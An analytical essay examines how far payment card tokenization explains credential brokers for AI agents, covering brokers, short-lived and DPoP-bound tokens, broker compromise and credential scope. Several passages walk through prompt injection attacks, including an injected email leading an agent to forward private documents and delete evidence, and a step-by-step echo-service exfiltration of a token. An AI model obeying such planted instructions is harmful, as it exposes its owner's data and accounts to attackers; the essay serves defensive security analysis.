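# Limits of the payment tokenization analogy for AI agent credentials

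## Card tokens, agent credentials and the argument that links them

Payment tokenization replaces a card number with a payment token, a substitute value that works only within set limits, such as one merchant, one device or one purchase. A shop can use the token to charge a customer without holding the card number, so a thief who copies the shop's records can buy little with them elsewhere. In the past few years, software companies have built something similar for AI agents. An agent here is a language model that takes actions by calling software tools, often over many steps. Many of those tools require a password-like key. The agent gets a stand-in for the key, and a separate program swaps in the real one once the agent can no longer access the request.

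Engineers often explain these agent systems by comparing them to payment cards. The comparison explains well how a program can use a secret it never sees. It also tends to reassure people, because many cardholders expect to resolve card misuse by calling the bank and getting a new card. Whether an agent's owner can expect a similar remedy depends on whether the protection comes from the token itself or from the banks, rules and procedures around it.

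### One card payment in order

When a customer pays an online shop $150 by card for a pair of headphones, the customer is the cardholder and the shop is the merchant. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card and approves or declines each charge. The acquirer is the shop's bank. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries card messages between the two banks and sets binding rules for banks and, through them, merchants. Mastercard signs no contracts with shops, according to a tutorial its staff gave to Federal Reserve analysts, reported in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013). Each shop joins through an acquirer, which answers to the network.

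The payment begins with authorization. According to *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024), the shop's checkout page sends the card details and the amount to a payment processor, the processor passes them to the acquirer, and the network routes the request to the issuer. The issuer checks for sufficient funds and signs of fraud, then approves or declines the request. Herbst-Murphy adds that automated tests check whether the card is valid and whether the account is open and in good standing, and that anti-fraud controls apply at several points along the route. In 2012, Mastercard claimed an average network response time of 130 milliseconds. A declined request also leaves a record that the issuer can later use to detect fraud.

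At this point the shop hands over the headphones, but no money has moved between the banks. The shop collects its approved transactions into a batch, typically at least once a day, and sends it through its acquirer to the network. In clearing, the network sorts the records by issuer and works out what each bank owes. In settlement, the issuer sends the funds to the acquirer. Clearing and settlement together usually take one to three business days, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the acquirer often credits the shop sooner, as a short-term loan. The shop receives somewhat less than $150 because it pays a fee of around 1% to 3%.

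The customer may then discover that the headphones never arrived, or that somebody else ordered them. The cardholder or issuer can dispute the payment and have it reversed through the card network, which is called a chargeback. The issuer can investigate, and if it finds the merchant at fault, it takes the money back from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. An acquirer that expects many disputes holds part of the merchant's takings in reserve until the deadline for disputes has passed. Card payments are reversible partly because every step has an identified party with a bank account that somebody else can debit.

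### Where the payment token replaces the card number

Without tokens, the shop sends the card number itself and often stores it for next time. The number is the same everywhere, so a thief who steals it from one shop can use it at another. In 2014 EMVCo, a consortium owned by six card networks, published a technical framework for replacing the card number with a token. Pandy and Crowe (2018) describe each party's role in *Industry Perspectives on the Evolution of EMV Payment Tokenization*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper. With the issuer's authorization, a token service provider generates the token and records the matching card number in a database called the token vault. The customer's phone wallet or the shop receives the token. At checkout the shop sends the token where the card number used to go. The token service provider looks up the card number in its vault, and the issuer approves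 or declines the charge as before.

The shop cannot do that lookup. Pandy and Crowe give the example of a husband who buys something with his phone and a wife who returns it without a receipt, using the same card on her own phone. The phones hold different tokens and the shop cannot see the card number they share, so it cannot find the sale and typically gives her store credit. The card networks were at first the only token service providers in the United States. Other firms have since taken up the role, but the mapping between tokens and card numbers stays with a party that has agreed to rules about keeping it.

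*EMV Payment Tokenisation* (EMVCo, 2024) puts as much weight on restricting each token to a device, a merchant or a kind of use as on replacing the card number. A token may also come with a cryptogram, a code computed for a single transaction, so that someone who intercepts the message cannot reuse it. If a customer loses a phone, the token service provider can delete that phone's token and issue another for the new phone without changing the card number.

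Payment processors also offer an older, simpler substitute for the card number, which Pandy and Crowe call a security token. The shop's processor or acquirer stores the card number and gives the shop a random value to keep in its customer database. The value protects stored records and typically never travels across the card network. "Card tokenization" can mean either this arrangement or EMVCo's payment tokens, and the difference matters for the comparison with agents. Both hide the card number from the shop, but EMVCo's payment token also restricts what its holder can do with it.

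### API keys, access tokens and agents

An API is an interface through which one program asks another for data or an action. The API provider, such as a mail host or code host, accepts a credential and carries out the request. The simplest credential is an API key, a long string that the provider issues to a customer and the customer's software sends with each request. *Building a stateless API proxy* shows one from GitHub, a code host, that is 40 letters and digits long. The user attaches permissions to the key. These permissions are its scope, which is the set of actions and resources the provider allows a credential to access. The programmer who wrote the piece wanted a key that could read their code snippets but not change them. GitHub offered only a single permission covering both, so the programmer built a proxy to enforce read-only access.

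An OAuth access token lets one company's software act on a user's account at another. The user signs in on the account provider's own page and approves a list of permissions, and the provider issues the software a token for those permissions. The software never receives the user's password. The access token often expires within hours, and the software can use a refresh token to get a new one.

Most of these are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them. A card number has much the same weakness when a shop asks for nothing else. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes moving agents to keys locked in hardware, describes what agents hold today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". Ambient means that anything running in the agent's environment can pick up the secret, and exportable means that the secret still works after someone copies it elsewhere.

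Only a few steps separate a key from an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and writes a structured call, such as a request to search a mailbox. An ordinary program, the host, executes the call. The result goes back into the text the model is working from and influences what it does next.

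An attacker can also exploit that loop through prompt injection, which is text placed in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions. A mailbox is an obvious place for such text because strangers can write to it. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* gives the example of an attacker who files a bug report with hidden instructions in a code repository. An agent assigned to resolve bug reports reads the instructions and follows them. They might tell the agent to send back every credential in its environment, and the attacker could then use those credentials without the agent for as long as they remained valid. They might also tell the agent to do something that requires no theft, such as deleting a branch of the code. In that case the attacker borrows the agent's authority, meaning everything a party can cause to happen with a credential,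 whether or not it can read the credential.

### One request through a credential broker

A credential broker is a component outside the agent that holds real credentials and either attaches them to the agent's requests or issues short-lived ones. The real credential is the key or access token that the API provider accepts. The agent gets a placeholder, which has no value to the API provider. Infisical makes a broker called Agent Vault, so it has a product to promote, but its description of one request is clear and fairly typical:

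1. The agent writes a request to GitHub's API and puts a placeholder, a string along the lines of "github_token", where the access token belongs.
2. A network setting in the agent's environment sends the request to the broker instead of to GitHub.
3. The broker identifies the agent, finds the rule it holds for GitHub and decrypts the real access token in its own memory.
4. The broker swaps the placeholder for the real token and forwards the request.
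5. GitHub carries out the request and replies, and the reply passes back through the broker to the agent.

The agent does its work without ever holding anything worth stealing, provided the broker runs in an environment the agent cannot get into. Infisical advises using a separate machine, because two containers on one machine share an operating-system kernel, and one flaw in it would expose the broker's secrets. Infisical lists Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain among the companies that have arrived at the same arrangement. NVIDIA's *How do I keep an AI coding agent from leaking my API keys* (2026) describes this arrangement for the API key billed for use of the language model itself.

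The process resembles a card payment. A stand-in travels part of the way, a trusted party swaps it for the real card number or credential, and the organization at the far end receives something it can act on. In step 5, however, the placeholder is gone before the request reaches GitHub, the API provider, which receives a normal authenticated call with no sign that an agent wrote it or that a broker completed it. Card issuers, which decide whether to approve a charge, told Pandy and Crowe that tokenization let them collect more information about whoever had requested the token, and that their approval rates had risen.

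### Where the comparison came from

Fly.io, a cloud hosting company, drew the comparison in *Tokenized Tokens*, a post that Plushcap (2023), an index of developer blogs, credits to Ben Toews and dates to July 12, 2023. The post is about protecting secrets in a web application, not about agents. Fly.io's main application ran on Rails, a framework for building websites, and the company trusted Rails less than any other part of its system. It had also begun to collect OAuth tokens from partner companies. If an attacker found what the post calls a "game-over Rails vulnerability", every secret that Rails could read would be exposed. Keeping the secrets in a dedicated store gave only limited protection, because code that can legitimately fetch a bearer token from the store can also be made to fetch it for an intruder.

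Fly.io's answer was a small proxy named Tokenizer. It holds the private key of an encryption key pair, so anyone with the public key can encrypt a secret but only Tokenizer can decrypt it. The encrypted package, or sealed secret, contains the credential. According to the project's documentation on pkg.go.dev (2023), it also specifies how Tokenizer should insert the credential into a request and check that the caller has permission to use it, for instance by a password. Rails stores the sealed secret but cannot decrypt it. When Rails needs the partner's API, it sends the request to Tokenizer with the sealed secret in an extra header. Tokenizer checks the password, decrypts the credential, writes it into the request and sends the request on.

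Fly.io's engineers saw that an intruder who controlled Rails could still read the real credential by addressing a request to his own server, or to any service that repeats back what it receives. To prevent this, a sealed secret can also carry a list of allowed hosts, and Tokenizer will send the credential only to those hosts. A copy of the documentation on ecosyste.ms shows the full example, in which Tokenizer will send a key for Stripe, the payment processor, only to Stripe's API.

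The company thought the approach "pretty similar" to the way payment processors tokenize card information, "hence the name". This wording suggests it meant the processor's kind of token, which hides a card number from a shop, although the allowed-host list partly serves the same purpose as EMVCo's restriction of a token to one merchant. A card token is meaningless without its entry in a vault, so the token service provider can cancel it by deleting the entry. Tokenizer, by contrast, keeps no database, and a sealed secret contains the credential itself in encrypted form. The operator would apparently have to change the real credential at the API provider or replace Tokenizer's own key to cancel one leaked sealed secret in the 2023 design.

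The allowed-host list also leaves an intruder able to misuse the key at allowed hosts. Someone who controls the Rails application has both the sealed secret and its password, because the application needs both to work. In the Stripe example, the intruder can never learn the key, but he can have Tokenizer send Stripe any request the key permits, including refunds if the key allows them. The protection is still useful because he can't continue from elsewhere after Fly.io removes him, provided he can't reach the proxy from outside. The documentation advises against giving the proxy a public address. Fly.io claimed a smaller attack surface for Tokenizer and made no claim about what a hijacked application could do at an allowed host.

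*Our Best Customers Are Now Robots*, a Fly.io post that sysdesign-wiki (2025) dates to April 8, 2025, brought agents into the argument. Fly.io had noticed that AI coding tools were driving the most growth on its platform, and it speculated about what else they might need, including secrets. A user who wants a language model to sort a Google Mail inbox could tokenize the account's OAuth token, so that the model gets a placeholder and an isolated machine substitutes the real token on the fly.

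The worry in that passage, raised half in jest, is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "poking through" people's mail, rather than a flaw in Rails or prompt injection. Fly.io offered a way to give access to the mail without giving permanent access to the account. This limits how long access lasts, but in the meantime the model can still read whatever mail the token reaches, and its provider processes that text. Prompt injection became the stated reason later, in descriptions like Infisical's. In *Sprites + Tokenizer*, a thread on Fly.io's forum, a user asked how to put Tokenizer in front of sandboxed agents after the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Tokenizer matched a newer product, Deno Sandbox. The same mechanism has now been used against three threats, and Fly.io drew the comparison with payment cards for the first, a hijacked web application. Its 2025 post still uses the word "tokenizing",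 but neither that post nor Infisical's article mentions cards.

An attacker who wanted to misuse Tokenizer in 2023 first had to find and exploit a software flaw, but sending a brokered agent an email may be enough to misuse it.

### The argument in three premises

Neither Fly.io post sets out the full case for trusting an agent with a placeholder on the strength of what happens with cards. Reconstructed, it would go like this:

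1. Theft of a reusable secret is a main route to harm.
2. A stand-in that is useless elsewhere closes that route.
3. The misuse that remains is tolerable.

If all three hold, it is reasonable to give an agent access to an account through a placeholder, much as it is to give a shop a payment token.

The premise about theft is the least controversial. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the security company GitGuardian of about 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits during 2024, 25% more than the year before. The paper adds that this is a vendor's figure and that finding a key in public code does not show that it still worked. Even so, keys plainly leak in large numbers, and an agent that keeps its context, logs and memory gives them more places to leak from. But the premise is that theft is a main route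 to harm, not necessarily the only one, so how much safer closing it makes things depends on how much harm comes by other routes.

The premise about the stand-in is an engineering claim. Whether it holds depends on the restrictions that come with the token for a card, and on the broker's isolation and list of allowed hosts for an agent. Small tests by Kenney and colleagues suggest that a broker can do this part well.

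Most of the weight falls on the claim that the remaining misuse is tolerable. For cards, four things support it:

- The action is narrow. A charge moves a stated amount of money to one merchant, and a token can restrict it further.
- A party outside the shop scores it. The issuer sees each request and can refuse it, whatever the shop's software has been tricked into sending.
- The payment is reversible, through a chargeback.
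- Liability rules say who bears a loss that nobody reverses, and cap the cardholder's share in many cases.

Tokenization supplies only part of the first of these. Issuers also approve or decline charges on bare card numbers, and cardholders can dispute those charges. The word "token" also covers blockchain tokens, which can lack these protections. Stripe's guide, *Tokenized payments*, warns that some forms of tokenized payment lack the fraud monitoring and chargebacks that serve as safety nets in traditional payment systems. For example, a person who sends blockchain tokens to the wrong address may struggle to get them back.

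So an agent's placeholder does not gain the four supports just because it resembles a payment token. Somebody has to show that they exist for the API in question, or that something else serves the same purpose. It is fair to ask the same of card tokens, and they can meet that demand. For agents, the early evidence is discouraging. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that few documented deployments reliably make an agent's actions traceable to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards. Kenney and colleagues, who build a broker, call a broker necessary but not sufficient, because hiding a key does not narrow what the API provider lets the key do.

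A defender of the comparison could reasonably reply that other safeguards might make the remaining misuse tolerable in a particular case. For example, a mail host may keep deleted messages for a while, a provider may offer read-only access, or a broker could refuse certain requests. But these safeguards don't follow from the comparison, so a person deciding whether to connect an agent would need to check for each one.

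### An assistant with a card token and a mailbox

Suppose a person asks an AI agent to buy a pair of $150 headphones and tidy up her mail. The agent gets a single-use payment token for the purchase, good for one charge of up to $150. For the mail, it gets a placeholder for an access token that allows reading, sending and deleting. A credential broker holds the real token and will send it only to her mail host.

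One of the unread messages, from a stranger, contains a prompt injection. Even if the assistant follows every instruction in it, it cannot give away her card number or her mail credential, because it has neither. On this point the comparison with cards holds completely for both accounts.

With the payment token, the assistant can be led to make one bad purchase of at most $150. The issuer still has to approve the request, the money goes to a merchant that an acquirer has signed up, and the cardholder can dispute the charge. If the assistant holds the mail placeholder, it can be led to search her mailbox for contracts and medical letters, forward them to the stranger, ask her bank for a password reset and pass on the link, write to her colleagues in her name, and delete the evidence. Each action is a well-formed request to the mail host, which is on the allowed list, so the broker attaches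 the real credential every time.

The pairing is deliberately uneven, but the technology doesn't require it to be. If the assistant had a stored card with a high credit limit and a mail credential that could read only one folder, the card would be the larger worry. Both secrets are hidden in the same way, but almost everything that happens after the request arrives is different.

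## What hiding the credential from the agent achieves

The assistant with the mail placeholder could not give away its owner's access token because it never held one. The comparison with cards assumes that theft is a main way harm occurs, and that a placeholder that is useless elsewhere prevents that harm. Both assumptions hold up fairly well, but "useless elsewhere" covers several separate protections, and a broker can provide some without the others.

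### How agents leak credentials

Most of the evidence on leaks points to carelessness. Agent skills are add-on packages of written instructions and code that teach an agent to use an outside service. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on a public marketplace. They searched the text and code for mishandled credentials, then ran 3,156 suspicious skills in a sandbox stocked with fake keys. They tested each one three times in normal use and three times with hostile text planted in material it would read. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that still looked suspicious and confirmed leaks in 520, or about 3% of the sample. They judged 437 negligent and 83 malicious.

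The negligent skills had 1,371 problems, of which 1,007 came from printing credentials in logs and other output. A programmer who prints an access token while testing a script usually shows it to nobody else, but agent frameworks copy the script's output into the model's context, and anyone who can get the agent to repeat that output can get the token. One Google Workspace skill printed both the access token and the refresh token in one logging statement. Another 237 skills leaked credentials in response to the planted text but did not do so consistently in normal use.

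A placeholder would make much of this harmless, because a script that reads its key from the environment and prints it would print the placeholder. It would not help with the 107 skills whose developers had written credentials into the published code. Those credentials were public before any user installed the skill, and Chen and colleagues found them in more than 50 independent copies of the code after the original developers had removed them. A placeholder also doesn't help when a skill runs the sign-in itself and receives the tokens directly. In that case the broker has to handle the sign-in too. *Tokenized Tokens* describes a companion program to Tokenizer that Fly.io built to do this.

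The keys in the sandbox were fake, so these figures measure opportunities for theft, not actual losses. But working systems have the same kind of openings. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One agent's shell start-up file contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and cloud credentials. Any process on the machine could read another agent's configuration file, which held all of that agent's stored credentials.

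### Three protections that are easy to confuse

A broker that fully closes the theft route has to provide three things:

- Secrecy: the agent cannot read the real credential.
- Host restriction: the broker sends the real credential only to the API provider it belongs to.
- Holder binding: a stolen placeholder or token fails in anyone else's hands.

Product descriptions emphasize secrecy, but it fails without host restriction. Suppose the assistant's broker replaces the placeholder with the mail token wherever it appears, without checking where the request is going. An attacker uses a prompt injection to tell the assistant to test its connection with an echo service, a public debugging website that replies with a copy of whatever it receives.

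1. The agent writes a request to the echo service and puts the placeholder where the access token belongs.
2. The network setting in the agent's environment sends the request to the broker.
3. The broker recognizes the placeholder, replaces it with the real access token and forwards the request to the echo service.
4. The echo service replies with a copy of the request, including the access token.
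5. The broker passes the reply to the agent, and the token is now in the text the model is working from.

The agent can now read the credential without breaking into anything. If the broker restricts hosts, as Tokenizer does with its list of allowed hosts, it stops at step 3 because the echo service is not the mail host. It either refuses the request or forwards it without the token.

Card payments have less need for a separate rule of this kind because the payment route already restricts where the card number can go. A shop that sends a payment token does not specify the card number's next destination. An agent specifies the destination of every request, so the broker's operator has to add the restriction.

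Host restriction also depends on the allowed host not returning credentials itself. Some APIs let a caller create new keys and return them in the response. If the real credential permits this, an agent can request a new key, and a broker that checks only the host will pass it back to the agent. To prevent this, the operator would have to block such requests or use a credential that cannot create others.

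### What one vendor's tests found

Kenney and colleagues tested secrecy and host restriction on Corvic Security Vault, a broker made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran two experiments in the company's sandbox on September 27, 2026. In each, the test code had access to one connector, which is a stored credential together with the host it belongs to. The code could name the connector but had no way to request the credential. One connector was for GitHub and the other for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

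The two experiments included 16 scored probes, and the team wrote down the expected result of each one before running it. Inside the sandbox, probes found no credential in 20 environment variables, 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials, or the request as the code had prepared it. Outside it, three echo services returned copies of requests with no credential in them, and OpenAI's API rejected a request for lack of authentication even while the GitHub connector was attached. An authenticated call to GitHub succeeded, although the test code had supplied no credential. This check was needed because a sandbox with no working network connection would have passed every test for leaks.

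All 16 probes gave the expected result, but the FRED connector did not work. It was configured to send the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the URL, so FRED responded that the key was missing. The security score was still perfect because nothing leaked and the team scored whether a connector works separately from whether it is secure. As a result of the failure, only one connector showed the full process working. Card networks carry payments between banks in agreed message formats, but someone setting up a broker has to meet each API provider's requirements individually.

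The probes were fixed scripts that looked for a credential in known places, so they don't show what a capable agent would find under a determined attacker's instructions. The team did not test redirects, in which an allowed host directs the caller to another address and a poorly designed broker might send the credential there. Nor did they test what happens when an attacker controls an allowed host. They consider running an established prompt injection benchmark against a brokered agent the most valuable next step.

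They also scored eight threats before and after adding the broker. Each score is the threat's likelihood times its impact, both rated from 1 to 5.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with excessive permissions | 20 | 15 |
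| Reuse of a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the team's judgments about its own company's product, and they only rank the threats, so a fall from 25 to 4 does not mean that the risk fell by 84%. The ranking is still plausible. The largest drops are for threats in which an attacker has to obtain the credential, and the excessive permissions score barely moves because hiding a credential doesn't change its scope. The drop from 20 to 15 may be a change of one point on one scale, since 20 has to be 4 times 5 and 15 has to be 3 times 5.

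The score for prompt injection looks generous. Going from 25 to 12 requires lowering both likelihood and impact, since 12 can only be the product of 3 and 4. A broker plausibly reduces the impact, because an injection can no longer extract a reusable key. The case for a lower likelihood is less clear, because the broker neither keeps hostile text away from the model nor makes the model ignore it. Kenney and colleagues themselves say that no published defense fully prevents prompt injection.

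### A proxy or a short-lived token

Corvic's broker attaches the credential to each request as it passes through. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes this arrangement and two others. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

- Model A is a proxy. The agent sends its request to the broker, which attaches the real credential and forwards the request.
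- Model B gives the agent a short-lived token. The broker uses the real credential to obtain a narrower token that expires within seconds or minutes, and the agent calls the API provider directly with it.
- Model C gives the agent the real long-lived credential and schedules its cancellation for when the task ends. If the cancellation fails, the agent has a permanent key.

Hartman discourages giving the agent the long-lived credential except for old APIs that offer no alternative. He recommends short-lived tokens wherever the API provider can issue them, and lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and GitHub among those that can. He objects to proxies mostly for practical reasons. Every request makes an extra hop, the proxy has to understand each API's format, and all of the agent's work stops if the proxy goes down.

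In *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents*, Posta argues that this preference is backward for most enterprises. A short-lived token is still a credential in the agent's memory, and a thief can use it until it expires. Hartman addresses this by binding the token to a key the agent holds, so that a copy of the token alone won't work. Posta accepts that this would solve the problem if every API provider checked the binding, but says few do. He says that GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and most access tokens for business software work without such a check. He gives no count of providers, and his company sells a proxy of the kind he recommends. But it is easy to check whether a particular API verifies the binding, and plain API keys are bearer credentials, which by definition work without one.

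Posta and Hartman's draft disagree less than they seem to, because the draft has the broker act as a proxy and check the binding wherever an API provider cannot. If Posta is right about the providers, an operator who followed the draft in full would run most requests through a proxy anyway. But the draft's minimum version requires only short-lived tokens and leaves the binding to a higher tier, so an operator who stopped at the minimum would give agents tokens that anyone who copied them could use until they expired.

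The risk of giving the agent a short-lived token depends on how the token is stolen. A token that lasts 60 seconds, as in the draft's example, is useless to someone who finds it in yesterday's logs, and logs were the largest source of leaks in Chen and colleagues' sample. But an attacker can use prompt injection to get the agent to send the token to a server that uses it immediately, and a minute is long enough for a program to download a folder of contracts. A proxy prevents this kind of theft because the agent has nothing the API provider would accept. It also lets the broker log or refuse each request, which the broker cannot do when the agent calls the provider directly.

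Short-lived tokens are not always available either. GitHub can issue them to an app that an organization has installed on its repositories. But Posta's agent is meant to act as a particular employee, which GitHub allows only after that employee approves access in a browser. The gateway then stores the resulting tokens for later calls. Both arrangements still require someone to store a longer-lived credential.

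Hartman's draft is not a standard. The IETF's tracker listed it as an individual submission that no working group had taken up, and its only known version expired on September 30, 2026. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, so the expiry is weak evidence about the quality of the ideas. An IETF working group has adopted a related draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), and is continuing it under a new name. The group has agreed to work on the document, but the text can still change a great deal.

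### Card cryptograms and sender-bound tokens

The cryptogram that can accompany a card token keeps a thief from reusing an intercepted payment message. The closest equivalent for access tokens is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. Hartman describes how it would work for an agent:

1. The agent generates a pair of keys, one private and one public, and gives the public key to the broker.
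2. The broker issues a token bound to that public key.
3. For each request, the agent uses its private key to produce a signature, called a proof, and sends the proof with the token.
4. The API provider checks the token and the proof, and rejects the request if the proof does not match the key.

A thief who finds the token in a log cannot produce the DPoP proof. In this respect DPoP is much like the cryptogram, since each adds fresh data that an old copy lacks.

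A card network can require support for cryptograms through its rules, but no comparable body can require every API provider to check DPoP proofs. As Posta points out, the service that issues a token has to bind it to a key, and the service that accepts it has to check the proof. If either one doesn't, anyone who holds the token can use it.

A cryptogram also covers less activity than a DPoP key. It goes with one transaction, so a person who intercepts it gets at most that transaction. A DPoP key can sign as many requests as the agent makes before the token expires. If an attacker copies both the token and the private key from the agent's memory, the binding no longer protects the token, and Hartman lists this as a remaining risk. *Agent Authenticator* proposes keeping the private key in hardware, which would make it much harder to copy.

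Hardware does not help when the attacker controls the agent's decisions. An agent that follows a prompt injection signs the malicious request with its own key, and the DPoP proof is valid because the request did come from the key's holder.

### Using a stolen placeholder through the broker

A thief who copies a placeholder from a log may still be able to use it without attacking the mail host. He can send a request to the broker, which replaces the placeholder with the real token. Whether this works depends on how the broker recognizes the agent, which varies a good deal between brokers.

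Some designs rely on location. In the one Maiti describes, each agent has its own small broker running beside it at a local address, so someone who copies the agent's settings to another computer has nothing to connect to. An intruder inside the agent's container can still use the broker, but the broker limits the rate of calls, the hosts they can reach and the amount of data sent in each request. Fly.io's Tokenizer can similarly tie a sealed secret to one machine on Fly.io's platform.

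In Corvic's system, the agent refers to a connector by an identifier that isn't meant to be secret, so the protection has to come from the platform recognizing which sandbox is calling. None of the 16 probes tried one customer's identifier in another customer's sandbox, and Kenney and colleagues list separation between customers among the things they did not verify. Their tests support secrecy and host restriction but give no evidence on holder binding.

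Posta's gateway serves many people, so it identifies them by login. A user signs in when the agent connects, and the agent's software then sends a signed login token with each call. The gateway uses the token to find that user's stored credential for GitHub, Slack or another service. The login token is on the agent's side of the connection, where Posta writes that nothing is worth stealing. But if the gateway accepts the token from anyone who holds it, a thief who can reach the gateway could have it attach any of the user's stored credentials to requests that its policy allows.

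Losing the gateway login is still better than losing the GitHub token itself. The thief has to be able to reach the gateway, which a company can keep off the public internet, and the company can see and block the calls in one place. But a login that gives access to several services may be more useful to a thief than a token for only one.

DPoP is easier to use between the agent and the broker than between the agent and the API provider, because one operator can control both ends and doesn't have to wait for a provider such as GitHub to support it. Hartman specifies DPoP for his proxy, which checks the proof before it attaches the real credential. The agent then holds a stand-in that fails without the matching private key, and the API provider receives the ordinary bearer credential it already accepts. Of the arrangements discussed here, this one comes closest to a payment token restricted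 to one device, with all three protections present.

This works only if the agent cannot bypass the broker. Hartman warns that an agent may find a credential in a configuration file or in another program's memory and call the API provider directly. He advises operators to block direct connections at the network level, because a hijacked agent can ignore a setting that tells it to use the broker but doesn't enforce this. Blocking may be impractical on a shared development machine, and the placeholder then gives less protection than it seems to.

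### The broker as a target

Keeping credentials away from agents means collecting them somewhere else. Posta's gateway stores every user's tokens in a database, which he calls a high-value target. Hartman rates a compromise of the component that handles credentials as the most severe threat in his design. He separates this component from the one that approves requests, so an attacker who breaks into the approving component gets no credentials. The credential-handling component erases each credential after use, though he concedes that it must hold the credential in memory for a moment.

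He cites the case of LiteLLM, a program that companies use to send requests to many AI providers, often with keys for all of them stored in it. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes. The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and anything stored in environment variables, and sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In one of the two versions, installing the package was enough to start the search, as Willison (2026) noted in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

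The size of the theft is unclear. Hartman writes that it affected about 500,000 corporate identities, while Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) gives an early estimate of 500,000 stolen credentials, which is a different quantity. LiteLLM confirms neither figure in its account.

The incident illustrates a broken broker less exactly than Hartman suggests. The malicious code took whatever secrets it found on any machine that installed it, including machines that used LiteLLM only as a component of other software. LiteLLM says the attack did not affect companies running its official packaged gateway, because that package specified exact versions of its components. Brokers would have helped on machines where agents held only placeholders, since the attackers would have found less to steal there, but the same code running on a broker's machine could have collected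 the credentials of every agent the broker served.

An attacker who compromises a broker may not need to steal the credentials. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) examines routers that sit between agents and language models and hold the accounts' credentials, much as LiteLLM does. Such a router can read every prompt and reply, and the agent cannot tell whether a reply came from the provider or was substituted. A coding agent that receives an altered instruction to run a command will run it with the developer's authority. A token vault is also a concentrated target for thieves, but the company that runs it has agreed to rules about protecting it, whereas anyone can install a credential broker on a spare machine.

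## How much a credential allows: one charge or a whole account

Even if nobody steals the assistant's mail credential, the assistant can still do whatever the credential permits. Whether that is acceptable depends first on how much it permits. An API credential can be limited as tightly as permission for a single card charge, but someone has to set those limits, and the API provider doesn't always offer a way to do it.

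### Five limits on authority

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation, paired with the resource it acts on, that the agent can cause its deployment to carry out at a given moment. Reading the issues in one code repository is one pair, and deleting that repository is another. The definition includes operations that no one has asked the agent to perform.

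A payment token can also restrict how much money moves, where it goes and when, so a comparison with cards needs these three limits as well. The table applies all five limits to the assistant that is buying headphones and tidying its owner's mail.

| Limit | Single-use card token | Mail credential |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay | Read, send and delete |
| Resource | One card account | Every stored message |
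| Amount | $150 | No limit on what the messages are worth |
| Destination | A merchant that accepts the card | Any email address |
| Time | One charge | Until the owner or mail host ends access |

The last row can mean a long time, because software can usually renew an expired access token. According to *OAuthHub* (Li, Tian and Jin, 2026), most OAuth providers end an app's access only after the app has been inactive for six months. An assistant that checks the mail every morning would never be inactive that long.

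The card token limits the direct loss to $150. The purchase could have side effects, such as giving a dishonest shop the owner's home address, but nothing a stranger writes to the assistant can raise the charge above that limit. The mail credential sets no such limit. The mail host receives the same request for a search for "contract" whether the mailbox contains an old gym membership or the terms of a company sale, and the request has no field for what the results are worth.

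The mail credential also gives access to accounts at other companies, since password-reset links arrive by email, but the permission screen for the mailbox didn't list any of these accounts. Some services require a second check, such as a code from the customer's phone, so the mailbox alone is not enough to get into them. Parkinson and colleagues exclude channels outside the declared deployment from their threat model. That is reasonable for a system that has to keep a list of permissions, but an owner who judged her risk from such a list would overlook the risk to other accounts, such as her bank account.

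Permissions also combine in a way that card limits don't. With two $150 tokens, the owner can lose at most $300, but two API permissions can together allow something that neither allows alone. Parkinson and colleagues cite the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant that can read and send email has all three. If it could only read, a hostile message couldn't make it forward contracts by email, though it might still leak them through a web browser if it had one. The owner therefore has to consider all of the agent's permissions together.

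### Card messages and API requests

Card authorization messages have traditionally followed ISO 8583, an international standard that gives each numbered field a set meaning. Field 4 holds the amount, field 42 identifies the merchant and field 49 gives the currency. Processors and issuers read field 4 the same way, which makes a $150 cap easy to enforce. Whoever checks it only has to compare two numbers and doesn't need to know what is being bought.

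Each API provider defines its own requests. The number 150 might set how many messages to show per page in one provider's request and identify the customer record to delete in another's. Deleting an unsent draft and deleting a code repository can both be "DELETE" requests to a web address. A broker that should allow the first and refuse the second needs rules written for each provider, and its operator has to revise them whenever the provider changes its API.

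OAuth scopes only partly solve this. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a type of operation, such as starting a transfer, but not its details. The API provider cannot distinguish the transfer a user wanted from any other transfer the scope permits.

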